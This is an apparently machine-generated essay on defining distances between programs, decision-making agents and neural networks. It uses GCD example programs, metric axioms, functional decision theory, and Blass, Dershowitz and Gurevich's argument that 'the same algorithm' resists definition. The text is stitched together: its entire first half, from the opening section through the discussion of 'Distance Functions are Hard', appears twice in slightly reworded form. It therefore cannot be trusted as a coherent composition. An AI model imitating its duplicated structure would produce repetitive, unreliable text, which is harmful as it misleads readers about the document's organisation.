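# Distances between programs and between models: why computations are hard to compare

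## What a distance between computations is for

A distance between computations is a rule that gives any two of them a number, which is larger the less alike they are. The computations may be short programs, agents that make decisions, or neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training. Software engineers want such a rule to find duplicated code. Some decision theorists want it to tell when another agent reasons as they do, and some neural network researchers want it to measure how closely a network follows a method that a person could understand. There are many candidate rules, but the known ones either contradict ordinary judgement on simple cases or depend on a choice that mathematics does not determine.

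A program is a specific text in a language that a machine can run. The function it computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the steps in between. Its trace on one input is the sequence of internal states it passes through. An algorithm is the method a program uses, which other programs can share while differing in detail. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms between programs and functions. Students who are taught one algorithm write many different programs for it, while mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for one function, sorting a list. "Algorithm" is the hardest of these notions to define, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no way of grouping programs captures it.

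### Five programs for one task

The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without remainder. For 21 and 6 it is 3. Euclid's method for finding it relies on the fact that any number dividing both x and y also divides their difference, so one can subtract the smaller from the larger and keep the same greatest common divisor. A program called Subtract does this by repeating one rule:

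- if x < y, replace y by y − x;
- if y < x, replace x by x − y;
- otherwise output x and stop.

Its trace on the input (21, 6) is (21, 6), (15, 6), (9, 6), (3, 6), (3, 3), and it outputs 3. It stops on every pair of positive inputs, because each round lowers the sum of the two numbers and neither reaches zero.

Remainder, the version with division, replaces the pair (x, y) with y and the remainder of x divided by y until the second number is 0, then outputs the first. Its trace on the same input is (21, 6), (6, 3), (3, 0). The first division replaces three subtractions. The difference can be much larger, since on (1000, 1) Subtract needs 999 rounds and Remainder needs one.

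Renamed is Subtract with longer variable names, such as "first_remaining_length" instead of "x". Table stores a million answers, one for each pair of numbers up to 1,000, and does no arithmetic. For any other pair it returns 1, which is correct only when the two numbers have no common divisor larger than 1.

Typo is Subtract with "x < y" in the first line mistyped as "x ≤ y". Any two numbers satisfy either x ≤ y or y < x, so one of the first two lines always applies and Typo never reaches the line that produces output. On (21, 6) it follows Subtract as far as (3, 3). Since 3 ≤ 3, y then becomes 0, and from (3, 0) the second line subtracts 0 from 3 forever. On any pair of positive inputs, Typo reaches (g, g), where g is their greatest common divisor, then moves to (g, 0) and stays there, with the right answer in x but never output.

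| Program | Rounds on (21, 6) | Output on (21, 6) | Output on (3000, 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 4 | 3 | 1000 |
| Remainder | 2 | 3 | 1000 |
| Renamed | 4 | 3 | 1000 |
| Table | one lookup | 3 | 1 |
| Typo | endless | none | none |

### How little the axioms settle

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets three conditions for all items p, q and r:

- d(p, q) = 0 exactly when p and q are identical;
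- d(p, q) = d(q, p), so the order of comparison makes no difference;
- d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r), the triangle inequality: a detour through a third item never shortens the way.

Together these conditions rule out negative values, since 0 = d(p, p) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, p) = 2d(p, q). A pseudometric relaxes only the first condition. Each item is still at distance 0 from itself, but two different items may also be at distance 0 from each other. A pseudometric often suits program texts better, because anyone who regards Renamed and Subtract as the same program wants the distance between them to be 0 even though their texts differ.

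We can define a metric in one line by giving identical texts distance 0 and all other pairs distance 1. The triangle inequality holds because two different texts p and r cannot both be identical to a third text q. This metric is valid but useless, because it makes Renamed exactly as far from Subtract as a chess program is.

Finer metrics are just as easy to construct. Any symmetric scoring of how unlike two programs seem becomes a metric if we rescale the scores for non-identical programs to lie between 1 and 2, because two distances of at least 1 add up to at least 2, the largest distance possible. One such metric puts Remainder nearer to Subtract than Typo is, and another puts Typo nearer. The axioms don't determine which is right, so the hard part is matching people's judgements of likeness, which depend partly on what the distance is for.

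### Agents that run the same algorithm

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory weighs only what her act causes, so she defects, since that pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent treats her choice as the output of a function that her twin also computes. Both twins will then make the same choice, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she cooperates.

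The theory's advice then depends on whether the other player is running "my" algorithm, and the theory's texts describe this condition in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of systems that compute the same function, like two calculators of different design that both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Soares and Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that the agent controls her twin's output "because those are the same algorithm". Subtract and Remainder compute the same function, but most programmers would probably say they are different algorithms.

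Exact twins are also rare, so we need a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so an agent who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. Suppose that if she defects, the other also defects with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $800,000 on average and defecting $201,000. With smaller stakes, the exact probability starts to matter. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and lone defection pays 3 to the defector and 0 to the victim. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of a match is above 0.75, so an agent should cooperate if she estimates it at 0.8 but not if she estimates it at 0.7.

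But the 0.8 in this example is a rate of agreement between decisions, and functional decision theory is supposed to disregard mere correlation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay, argues that the theory therefore needs a precise measure of how similar two algorithms are, one that depends neither on how often their decisions agree nor on irrelevant traits such as a shared sense of humour. It questions whether any privileged measure of this kind exists. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, goes further and denies that there is an objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, or similar ones. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing negative numbers, or it might just write positive numbers that way.

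One can set aside the question of fact by giving the agents a number. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) studies players who each submit a policy to play the dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy observes a number that measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest case, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates when the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, so if both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. When the payoff from mutual cooperation is at least twice that from mutual defection, neither player gains by changing her threshold, because lowering it lets her defect more often but also widens the gap, which makes the other policy defect more often too.

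So a single number can support cooperation, but the kind of cooperation depends on the difference function. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, any outcome at least as good for both players as mutual defection is an equilibrium under some difference function. With the smaller payoffs above, one such outcome has one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time. The first player then averages 4/3 and the second 7/3. If the function is symmetric, is lowest between copies and meets one further condition, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. These conditions resemble the metric axioms and constrain the outcome here, but many difference functions still satisfy them.

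### Networks that follow an understandable algorithm

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network does internally. Human programmers usually write a program in separate pieces so that others can see how it works. LukasM's AI Alignment Forum post *Algorithmic Similarity* (2019) points out that programs made by gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks through many small adjustments, can be much harder to separate into pieces. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett proposed using a theory of similarity to penalise a network during training when its internal operations are too unlike some understandable algorithm. He hoped to combine the performance of neural networks with the legibility of older, hand-written methods such as tree search.

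Barnett's comment is a few sentences long and names no measure, so it is little more than evidence that Barnett wants one. For the use Barnett describes, training would need to evaluate the penalty repeatedly, and the penalty would have to shrink gradually as the network came closer to the algorithm. The metric with only the values 0 and 1 would stay at 1 until the match was perfect, so it could not guide training.

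A network will often get some inputs wrong, too. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) avoids this difficulty by comparing only algorithms that attempt the same problem and halt within a fixed time on a chosen finite set of inputs. This restriction is sensible for finding near-duplicate code, but it excludes Typo, which never halts, and it would not distinguish Table from a correct program if all the chosen inputs were below 1,000.

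### The warning in "Distance Functions are Hard"

*Distance Functions are Hard*, a 2019 post on the same forum, argues that researchers should be suspicious when they conclude that only a distance function is missing. They may have made what the post calls a wrong-way reduction, which exchanges a problem for another that is no easier. One example is the sentence "If Lincoln were not assassinated, he would not have been impeached". To judge it, one has to pick the imagined world closest to the actual one, which could be a world where Lincoln survives his wounds, Booth misses, or someone discovers the plot the day before. Saying "take the closest" doesn't explain how to choose among them. The post gives functional decision theory as another example, because its advice to cooperate with similar algorithms leaves "similar" unexplained.

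The post's evidence is modest. Its author worked on algorithm similarity with a small group for a couple of hours in 2018 and gave up on an approach through small edits. The author also leafed through the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, which is more than 700 pages long, and found that most of the applied distances were obvious uses of existing mathematical structure, such as counting edits between strings. The author offers the conclusion with "medium confidence" and attributes the difficulty partly to the right distance depending on one's values.

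A commenter objected that face-recognition systems learn a distance between photographs and work well. The author accepted this and narrowed the claim to distances that someone must specify fully in advance. The reply seems right to me, but it still leaves comparing programs among the difficult cases.

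## What a distance between computations is for

A distance between computations is a rule that gives any two of them a number, which is larger the less alike they are. The computations may be short programs, agents that make decisions, or neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts. Software engineers want such a rule to find duplicated code. Some decision theorists want it to tell when another agent reasons as they do, and some researchers who study neural networks want it to measure how closely a network follows a method that a person could understand. There are many candidate rules, but the known ones either contradict ordinary judgement on simple cases or rest on a choice that mathematics does not determine.

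A program is a text in a particular language that a machine can run. The function it computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the steps in between. Its trace on one input is the sequence of internal states it passes through. An algorithm is the method a program uses, and programs that differ in detail can share the same one. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms between programs and functions. For example, students taught one algorithm write many different programs for it, and mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for one function, sorting a list. "Algorithm" is the hardest of these terms to define, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no way of grouping programs captures it.

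### Five programs for one task

The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without remainder. For 21 and 6 it is 3. Euclid's method for finding it relies on the fact that any number dividing both x and y also divides their difference, so one can subtract the smaller from the larger and keep the same greatest common divisor. A program called Subtract does this by repeating one rule:

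- if x < y, replace y by y − x;
- if y < x, replace x by x − y;
- otherwise output x and stop.

On the input (21, 6) its trace is (21, 6), (15, 6), (9, 6), (3, 6), (3, 3), and it outputs 3. It stops on every pair of positive inputs, because each round lowers the sum of the two numbers and neither reaches zero.

Remainder, the version with division, replaces the pair (x, y) with y and the remainder of x divided by y until the second number is 0, then outputs the first. Its trace on the same input is (21, 6), (6, 3), (3, 0). The first division replaces three subtractions. The difference can be much larger. On (1000, 1), Subtract takes 999 rounds and Remainder takes one.

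Renamed is Subtract with long variable names, such as "first_remaining_length" instead of "x". Table does no arithmetic. It stores a million answers, one for each pair of numbers up to 1,000, and returns 1 for every other pair, which is correct only when the two numbers have no larger common divisor.

Typo is Subtract with "x < y" mistyped as "x ≤ y" in the first line. Any two numbers satisfy either x ≤ y or y < x, so one of the first two lines always applies and Typo never reaches the output line. On (21, 6) it follows Subtract as far as (3, 3). There 3 ≤ 3 holds, so y becomes 0, and from (3, 0) the second line subtracts 0 from 3 forever. On any pair of positive inputs, Typo reaches (g, g), where g is the greatest common divisor, then moves to (g, 0) and stays there, so x holds the right answer but Typo never outputs it.

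| Program | Rounds on (21, 6) | Output on (21, 6) | Output on (3000, 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 4 | 3 | 1000 |
| Remainder | 2 | 3 | 1000 |
| Renamed | 4 | 3 | 1000 |
| Table | one lookup | 3 | 1 |
| Typo | endless | none | none |

### How little the axioms settle

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets three conditions for all items p, q and r:

- d(p, q) = 0 exactly when p and q are identical;
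- d(p, q) = d(q, p), so the order of comparison makes no difference;
- d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r), the triangle inequality: a detour through a third item never shortens the way.

Together these conditions rule out negative values, since 0 = d(p, p) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, p) = 2d(p, q). A pseudometric relaxes only the condition about zero. Each item is still at distance 0 from itself, but two different items may also be at distance 0 from each other. A pseudometric often suits program texts better, because anyone who regards Renamed and Subtract as the same program wants the distance between them to be 0 even though their texts differ.

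It is easy to define a metric on programs. For example, we can set the distance to 0 for programs with identical text and 1 for all other pairs. This satisfies the triangle inequality, which could fail only if programs p and r differed while a third program q was identical to both, and that is impossible. But the metric is useless because it puts Renamed and a chess program at the same distance from Subtract.

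Finer metrics are just as easy to define. Any symmetric score of how different two programs seem becomes a metric if the scores for non-identical programs are rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, because two steps of at least 1 always add up to at least 2. One such metric puts Remainder nearer to Subtract than Typo is, and another puts Typo nearer. The metric axioms don't determine which is right, so the hard part is matching people's judgements of likeness, which depend partly on what the distance is for.

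### Agents that run the same algorithm

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, each in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what her act causes, so she should defect, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Both twins reason this way and leave with $1,000 each. Under functional decision theory, which the paper proposes, the agent treats her choice as the output of a function that her twin also computes. Both twins then make the same choice, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

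The argument then depends on whether the other player is running "my" algorithm, and the theory's proponents describe this condition in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of systems that compute the same function, like two calculators of different design that both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Soares and Levinstein write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the agent controls her twin's output "because those are the same algorithm". Subtract and Remainder compute the same function, but most programmers would probably say they are different algorithms.

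Exact twins are also rare, so a comparison needs to give a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so that one who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. Suppose that one who defects likewise expects defection with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $800,000 on average and defecting $201,000. With smaller stakes, the exact probability starts to matter. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Cooperating is then better only if the probability of a match is above 0.75, so an agent who estimates it at 0.8 should cooperate, but one who estimates it at 0.7 should defect.

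But the 0.8 in this example is a rate of agreement between decisions, and functional decision theorists want to disregard mere correlation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay, argues that the theory therefore needs a precise measure of how similar two algorithms are, one that doesn't depend on how often their decisions agree or on irrelevant traits, such as whether the two agents make similar jokes. It expresses doubt that any such privileged measure exists. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill goes further and denies that there is an objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, or similar ones. For example, a foreign calculator that shows every answer with its sign reversed might be computing negatives, or people there might just write positive numbers with a minus sign.

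One can set the question of fact aside by giving the agents a number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2022) study players who each submit a policy to play the dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. In a simple case, a policy consists of a threshold and cooperates when the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. When the payoff from mutual cooperation is at least twice that from mutual defection, neither player gains by changing her threshold. Lowering it makes her own policy defect more often, but it also widens the gap, so the other policy defects more often against her.

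So a single number can support cooperation, but what kind depends on the difference function. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, any outcome at least as good for both players as mutual defection is an equilibrium under some difference function. With the smaller payoffs above, one such outcome has one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time, for average payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3. If the function is symmetric, is lowest between copies and meets one further condition, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. These restrictions resemble the metric axioms. They constrain the best equilibrium, but many difference functions still satisfy them.

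### Networks that follow an understandable algorithm

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network does internally. Human programmers usually write programs in separate pieces so that others can see how they work. LukasM (2019) points out in *Algorithmic Similarity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that programs produced by gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks through many small adjustments, can be much harder to break into parts. In a comment on that post, Matthew Barnett proposed using a theory of similarity to penalise a network during training when its internal operations are too unlike some understandable algorithm. He hoped to combine the performance of neural networks with the legibility of older, hand-written methods such as tree search.

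Barnett's comment is a few sentences long and names no measure, so it is little more than evidence that someone wants one. It does make clear that training would need to evaluate the penalty repeatedly, and that the penalty would have to shrink gradually as the network came closer to the algorithm. The metric with only the values 0 and 1 would stay at 1 until the match was perfect, so it could not guide training.

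A network will often get some inputs wrong, too. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing only algorithms that are meant to solve the same problem and that halt within a fixed time on a chosen finite set of inputs. This restriction is sensible for finding near-duplicate code, but it excludes Typo, and whether Table counts as correct depends on whether any of the chosen inputs exceed 1,000.

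### A warning about missing distances

Another 2019 forum post, *Distance Functions are Hard*, advises being suspicious whenever a researcher concludes that all they need is a distance function. The conclusion may be what the post calls a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a problem with one that is no easier. One of its examples is the claim that Lincoln would not have been impeached if he had not been assassinated. Judging this claim requires picking the world closest to ours in which he was not assassinated. He might have survived his wounds, Booth might have missed, or someone might have discovered the plot the day before, and choosing among these requires a definition of "closest". The post describes the same problem in functional decision theory, where the advice to cooperate with similar algorithms does not explain what "similar" means.

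The evidence behind the warning is modest. Its author worked on algorithm similarity with a small group for a couple of hours in 2018 and gave up on an approach based on small edits. The author also leafed through the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, which is more than 700 pages long, and found that most of the applied distances were obvious uses of existing mathematical structure, such as counting edits between strings. The author has "medium confidence" in the conclusion, and argues that the problem is hard partly because the right distance depends on one's values.

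A commenter objected that face-recognition systems learn a distance between photographs and work well. The author agreed and narrowed the claim to distances that someone must fully specify in advance. Learned distances are of limited help with programs, though, because a face-recognition system can learn from photographs that people have already sorted by person, and there is no agreed sorting of programs by algorithm.

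### Four demands

The uses above suggest four demands on a distance, and the five programs give each of them something to bite on.

1. It should ignore renaming and layout, so Subtract and Renamed should be at distance 0 or close to it.
2. It should separate different methods for one function, so Subtract and Remainder should be clearly apart.
3. It should give small values to small changes of method. Typo differs from Subtract in one comparison and should be near it; Table should be far away, although it agrees with Subtract on a million inputs.
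4. People should be able to estimate it, at least roughly, for the computations they care about.

LukasM treats the first two as plain intuitions. Renaming a variable generally doesn't change the algorithm, whereas the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out multiples, differs fundamentally from the AKS test, which checks an algebraic identity. Sohail and Ali require only that two implementations of the same algorithm, such as Subtract and Renamed, be closer together than implementations of different algorithms. They don't require a distance of zero, because forcing such distances to zero has caused trouble in image recognition, where systems can end up representing every image alike.

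The demand for an estimate is the most open to dispute. No procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function on infinitely many inputs. On a finite set of inputs, one can run both programs and compare their outputs if both halt, but someone who runs Typo has to decide when to stop waiting. LukasM replied to a commenter that a classification can be enlightening without being computable in general. Such a classification may be enough for a philosopher asking what "the same algorithm" means, but Barnett's penalty would need actual numbers.

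Even a distance that met all four demands would leave some comparisons undecided. *Logical Correlation*, a post that proposes a formula for how strongly two programs' outputs are correlated, acknowledges that it has no way to weigh "computed the same output in a different way" against "computed a different output in a similar way". Remainder gets the same answers as Subtract by a different method, while Typo follows Subtract's method but never gives an answer. The four demands don't determine which of them is closer to Subtract.

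## Whether "the same algorithm" has a definite meaning

A distance that distinguishes between methods needs some account of when two methods differ. During a panel on the future of logic, the logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm, and when they merely compute the same function. This was one of three problems he called "probably pie-in-the-sky".

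Shore was asking for an equivalence relation, a yes-or-no relation that meets three conditions. Every program is equivalent to itself. If p is equivalent to q, then q is equivalent to p. If p is equivalent to q and q to r, then p is equivalent to r, which is called transitivity. Any such relation sorts programs into groups, with each program in exactly one group, so an algorithm could be defined as one of these groups.

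In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich use examples rather than a theorem to argue that no grouping of programs by algorithm works. The examples support three premises: competent people disagree about which programs share an algorithm, one person's answer changes with the purpose, and the relation may fail to be transitive even when the person and the purpose stay fixed. They consider only deterministic programs that do a bounded amount of work per step and don't interact with anything while running. This strengthens their case, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

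### Yanofsky's groups of programs

Yanofsky had already built a relation of this kind for a small language. Its programs start from three operations on whole numbers: output zero, add one, and pick out one of the inputs. Larger programs run one program after another, run two on the same input and keep both outputs, or repeat a step as many times as an input specifies. Every program halts, so the language has no counterpart to Typo.

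Yanofsky then lists rewrites that leave a program "essentially" the same, such as merging two unrelated loops that run the same number of times, taking one pass out of a loop and performing it separately, or deleting work whose result the program never uses. Two programs express the same algorithm if some series of these rewrites turns one into the other. This relation is transitive because one series of rewrites can follow another.

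Yanofsky's main theorem is that these groups form a category with products and a form of recursion, and that it is the initial category with that structure. A category is a collection of objects linked by arrows that can be composed, and "initial" means that exactly one structure-preserving map leads from this category to each of the others. The programs themselves don't form a category, because doing f and g as a unit and then h is a different text from doing f and then g and h as a unit. The rewrites therefore have a mathematical motivation, but the theorem doesn't show that they match anyone's judgement, and Yanofsky doesn't claim that it does. He writes that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision", and he expects others to propose more rewrites, or fewer. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) still defines an algorithm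 as a group of essentially similar programs.

Yanofsky's language has no variable names, so Subtract and Renamed would have the same description in it. It is harder to tell whether Subtract and Remainder would end up in the same group. The language's only built-in arithmetic is adding one, so a programmer has to construct both subtraction and division from that. The grouping could depend on how she does it.

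### How a low-level language hides a difference

Blass and colleagues describe a similar problem with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. Suppose the machine writes 21 as 21 marks in a row. The natural way to divide by 6 is to remove six marks at a time until fewer than six remain, which is repeated subtraction. Remainder then does the same thing as Subtract, and the question of whether they are one algorithm never comes up. The programmer could keep them distinct by converting the numbers to decimal and doing long division, but it would then be unclear whether the conversion changed the algorithm, and whether converting to binary would have given yet another.

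For this reason they write their programs as abstract state machines, which describe how a state changes in one step. An abstract state machine can treat any operation as a single step, including taking a remainder, so Subtract and Remainder stay distinct. These machines also have a natural equivalence relation, called behavioural equivalence. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent when they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from each state to the next.

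Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that behavioural equivalence is the right relation. If a program specifies only what each step achieves, not how, then two programs with identical steps should count as one algorithm. Blass and colleagues reply that the relation is too strict. Remainder does in one step what Subtract does in several, yet one can reasonably view them as the same algorithm. Behavioural equivalence even counts Subtract and Renamed as different algorithms, because variable names are part of the state.

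The relation also allows large differences in the work done within a step. Take a procedure that makes six yes-or-no queries, where each answer determines the next query. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 possible queries, but each run makes only six. Another procedure makes all 63 and looks up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2⁶³ combinations of answers. If both do all their work in one step, they are behaviourally equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this result. They say that anyone who cares about the extra work should rewrite both programs so that the state records which queries they made, which makes the programs no longer equivalent. So Boker's relation gives a definite answer, but only after someone has decided what counts as a step and what the state records.

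### What people call Euclid's algorithm

There are good reasons to call Subtract and Remainder different algorithms. Subtract is slower, and a child who can subtract but not divide could carry it out. But mathematicians seem to call both of them Euclid's algorithm. When asked what Euclid's algorithm is, they usually give the version with division, although Euclid described the one with subtraction.

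People use the name even more broadly than this. Suppose we change Remainder so that it replaces x with its distance to the nearest multiple of y, above or below, instead of with the remainder. The method still works, for the same reason that subtraction does. On the input (15, 9), Remainder goes through (9, 6) and (6, 3) before it ends at (3, 0). The new version replaces 15 with 3, its distance to 18, so it goes through only (9, 3) before it ends at (3, 0). The two runs share no intermediate state and differ in length, but Blass and colleagues report that people call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

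Blass and colleagues also describe a program that they consider really different, because it comes from another proof that a greatest common divisor exists. It keeps x and y fixed and stores a candidate z, which starts out equal to x. If z fails to divide x or y, the remainder becomes the new candidate. On (15, 9), z takes the values 15, 9, 6 and 3, the same numbers that appear in Remainder's run before the final 0. So on this input, a program built on a different idea follows Remainder more closely than another program called Euclidean does. On (21, 13) the sequences differ, because z jumps from 5 to 1 while Remainder also goes through 3 and 2. Blass and colleagues don't rule out that someone would call this program Euclidean too, or that "the same idea" has no clear meaning.

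One argument that "the same algorithm" can't be precisely defined is that people disagree about which algorithms are the same. The evidence for this disagreement is how people talk, rather than a survey. Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) object in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions* that people will inevitably disagree until someone gives a precise definition, so their disagreement is weak evidence that no definition is possible. This seems right, since a good enough definition might persuade people to give up some of their present opinions.

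Bergstra and Middelburg think that programs can express the same algorithm to different degrees, and that several relations may be worth studying even if none captures the whole notion. They construct one such relation for very simple programs, which set and read single bits, jump forward and stop. Two of these programs are equivalent if they behave identically, or if one can be turned into the other by renumbering the scratch bits, exchanging 0 and 1 in a scratch bit throughout, or swapping neighbouring instructions whose order never matters. They prove that equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps. Even for these simple programs, they are unsure about some cases, such as whether replacing a useless instruction just before the program stops with a jump to the next line changes the algorithm.

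### What the comparison is for

The second premise doesn't depend on people disagreeing. Blass and colleagues imagine two programs, P and Q, that compute functions f and g. Each runs in linear time, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the length of the input, and in logarithmic space, meaning its memory grows only in proportion to the number of digits in that length. We want to compute f(g(x)).

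One way is to run Q on x, store the whole result g(x), and run P on it. This takes linear time, but the stored result may be about as long as x. Another way is to start P immediately and, whenever P has to read a character of g(x), run Q from the beginning until it produces that character, keeping only that character. This takes only logarithmic space, but in general it takes quadratic time. For an input of a million characters, ignoring constant factors, storing the result takes a million steps and a million characters of memory, while rerunning Q takes a trillion steps but can keep track of its place with counters of about 20 bits.

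Someone with a strict limit on time or memory has to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both may regard the choice as an implementation detail. A mathematician who wants to extend a method to new objects may not care about time or memory. She cares that division in Remainder always leaves something smaller than the divisor, because this lets the same method work for polynomials, with the degree as the measure of size.

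Gurevich had made a similar argument earlier, in an exchange with the computer scientist Leslie Lamport about ring buffers. A ring buffer holds items waiting to be sent on in N slots, which it uses in rotation. One program implements it with two processes, one that puts items in and one that takes them out. Another uses N processes, one for each slot. In *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lamport claims that such a difference is no more fundamental than the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

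Gurevich and Huggins, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, prove that the two programs match move for move, but only by ignoring some differences between states. The two-process program counts items with whole numbers that grow without limit, while the other uses single bits, so the proof treats many values of the growing counters as the same. On a computer with little memory, those counters would eventually overflow. With N slots, the processes share N + 2 memory locations in the two-process program and 2N in the other. For 100 slots, that is 102 locations versus 200, which matters if sharing uses a lot of resources.

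Gurevich and Huggins list four reasonable definitions of equivalence:

- the programs give the same outputs;
- they give the same outputs and their running times grow at the same rate;
- they give the same outputs in exactly the same time;
- no observer can detect any difference between their runs.

The two ring buffers are equivalent even when the definition requires exactly equal times, but an observer who can inspect memory can tell them apart. Gurevich and Huggins conclude that no single definition of equivalence is best for all purposes.

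Whether two programs are equivalent can also depend on what else is running. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) compares a program that sets x to 1 and then adds 1 with a program that sets x to 1 and then to 2. They are equivalent if nothing can interrupt them. But if another process sets x to 5 between the two instructions, the first program ends with x equal to 6 and the second with x equal to 2.

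### Chains of small changes

Blass and colleagues argue that one person's judgements about which programs share an algorithm may not form an equivalence relation, even if she judges for a single purpose and never changes her mind. They point to chains in which each program seems to share an algorithm with the next, but the first and last seem to have different algorithms.

Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one element as a pivot, putting the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorting each part in the same way. A common refinement uses the median of three elements as the pivot. The first pivot could also be the median of five elements, or of seven, and few people would call the result of such a change a new algorithm. For a list of 101 elements, 50 such changes lead from a single element to the median of the whole list. There are faster ways to find a median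 than sorting, so Blass and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they say that finding this one is practically as hard as sorting. The example still works if the program finds the median by sorting the elements it has picked. The last program in the chain then sorts the entire list before quicksort proper begins. The chain is also a useful test for a recent metric based on short translations, described in a later section.

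If both question-asking procedures keep a record of their questions, they are the ends of another chain. Procedure k asks the first k of the 63 questions, working down the tree level by level. It then uses a table with 2ᵏ rows to find how far the answers lead, and asks any further questions it needs one at a time. Procedure 1 is the one that asks six questions, and procedure 63 is the one that asks them all. The chain between them has 62 steps, each of which adds at most one question to a run.

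A third example is how Blass sorts exam papers. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each by insertion (putting one paper at a time into its place), and then merges the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers, stacks of one give mergesort and a single stack of 64 gives insertion sort, with stacks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in between. Yanofsky gives mergesort and insertion sort as examples of algorithms that are "clearly very different", but he presents this as a judgement and doesn't prove that no series of his rewrites connects them.

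If the relation were transitive, 62 small steps that each preserve the algorithm would make the two ends of the question chain the same algorithm. To avoid this, we would have to pick a step at which the algorithm changes, and no step stands out. This is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Bergstra and Middelburg's relation can't link fast programs to slow ones in this way, because every change it permits keeps the number of execution steps the same. But this restriction rules out changes that many people would consider harmless.

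### From a relation to a distance

A distance handles such chains much better, because nobody has to say where the algorithm changes. If neighbours in the question chain are 0.01 apart, the triangle inequality allows the ends to be up to 0.62 apart. One can still call programs "the same" when they are less than 0.1 apart, even though this rule isn't transitive, because a distance doesn't require it to be.

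This only works if each small step has a distance greater than 0. Under a pseudometric, programs at distance 0 from each other form groups of the kind Shore wanted, because if A is at distance 0 from B, and B from C, then A is at distance 0 from C. So if one kind of change has distance 0, any number of such changes does too. This can be a problem even for renaming variables. Blass and colleagues give the example of lengthening the names bit by bit until each is as long as *War and Peace*. A real compiler would have to read and compare these names, and might crash. The distance can stay at 0 for someone interested only in the method, but someone who has to compile the program needs each lengthening to have a distance greater than 0.

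The size of a step also depends on what we measure. If we count the questions asked during a run, the whole question chain adds 57, and no step adds more than one. If we count the rows of the table, the last step alone adds 2⁶², half of the final table. Blass and colleagues see each step as a minor bookkeeping difference, which is plausible if we count questions but not if we count rows.

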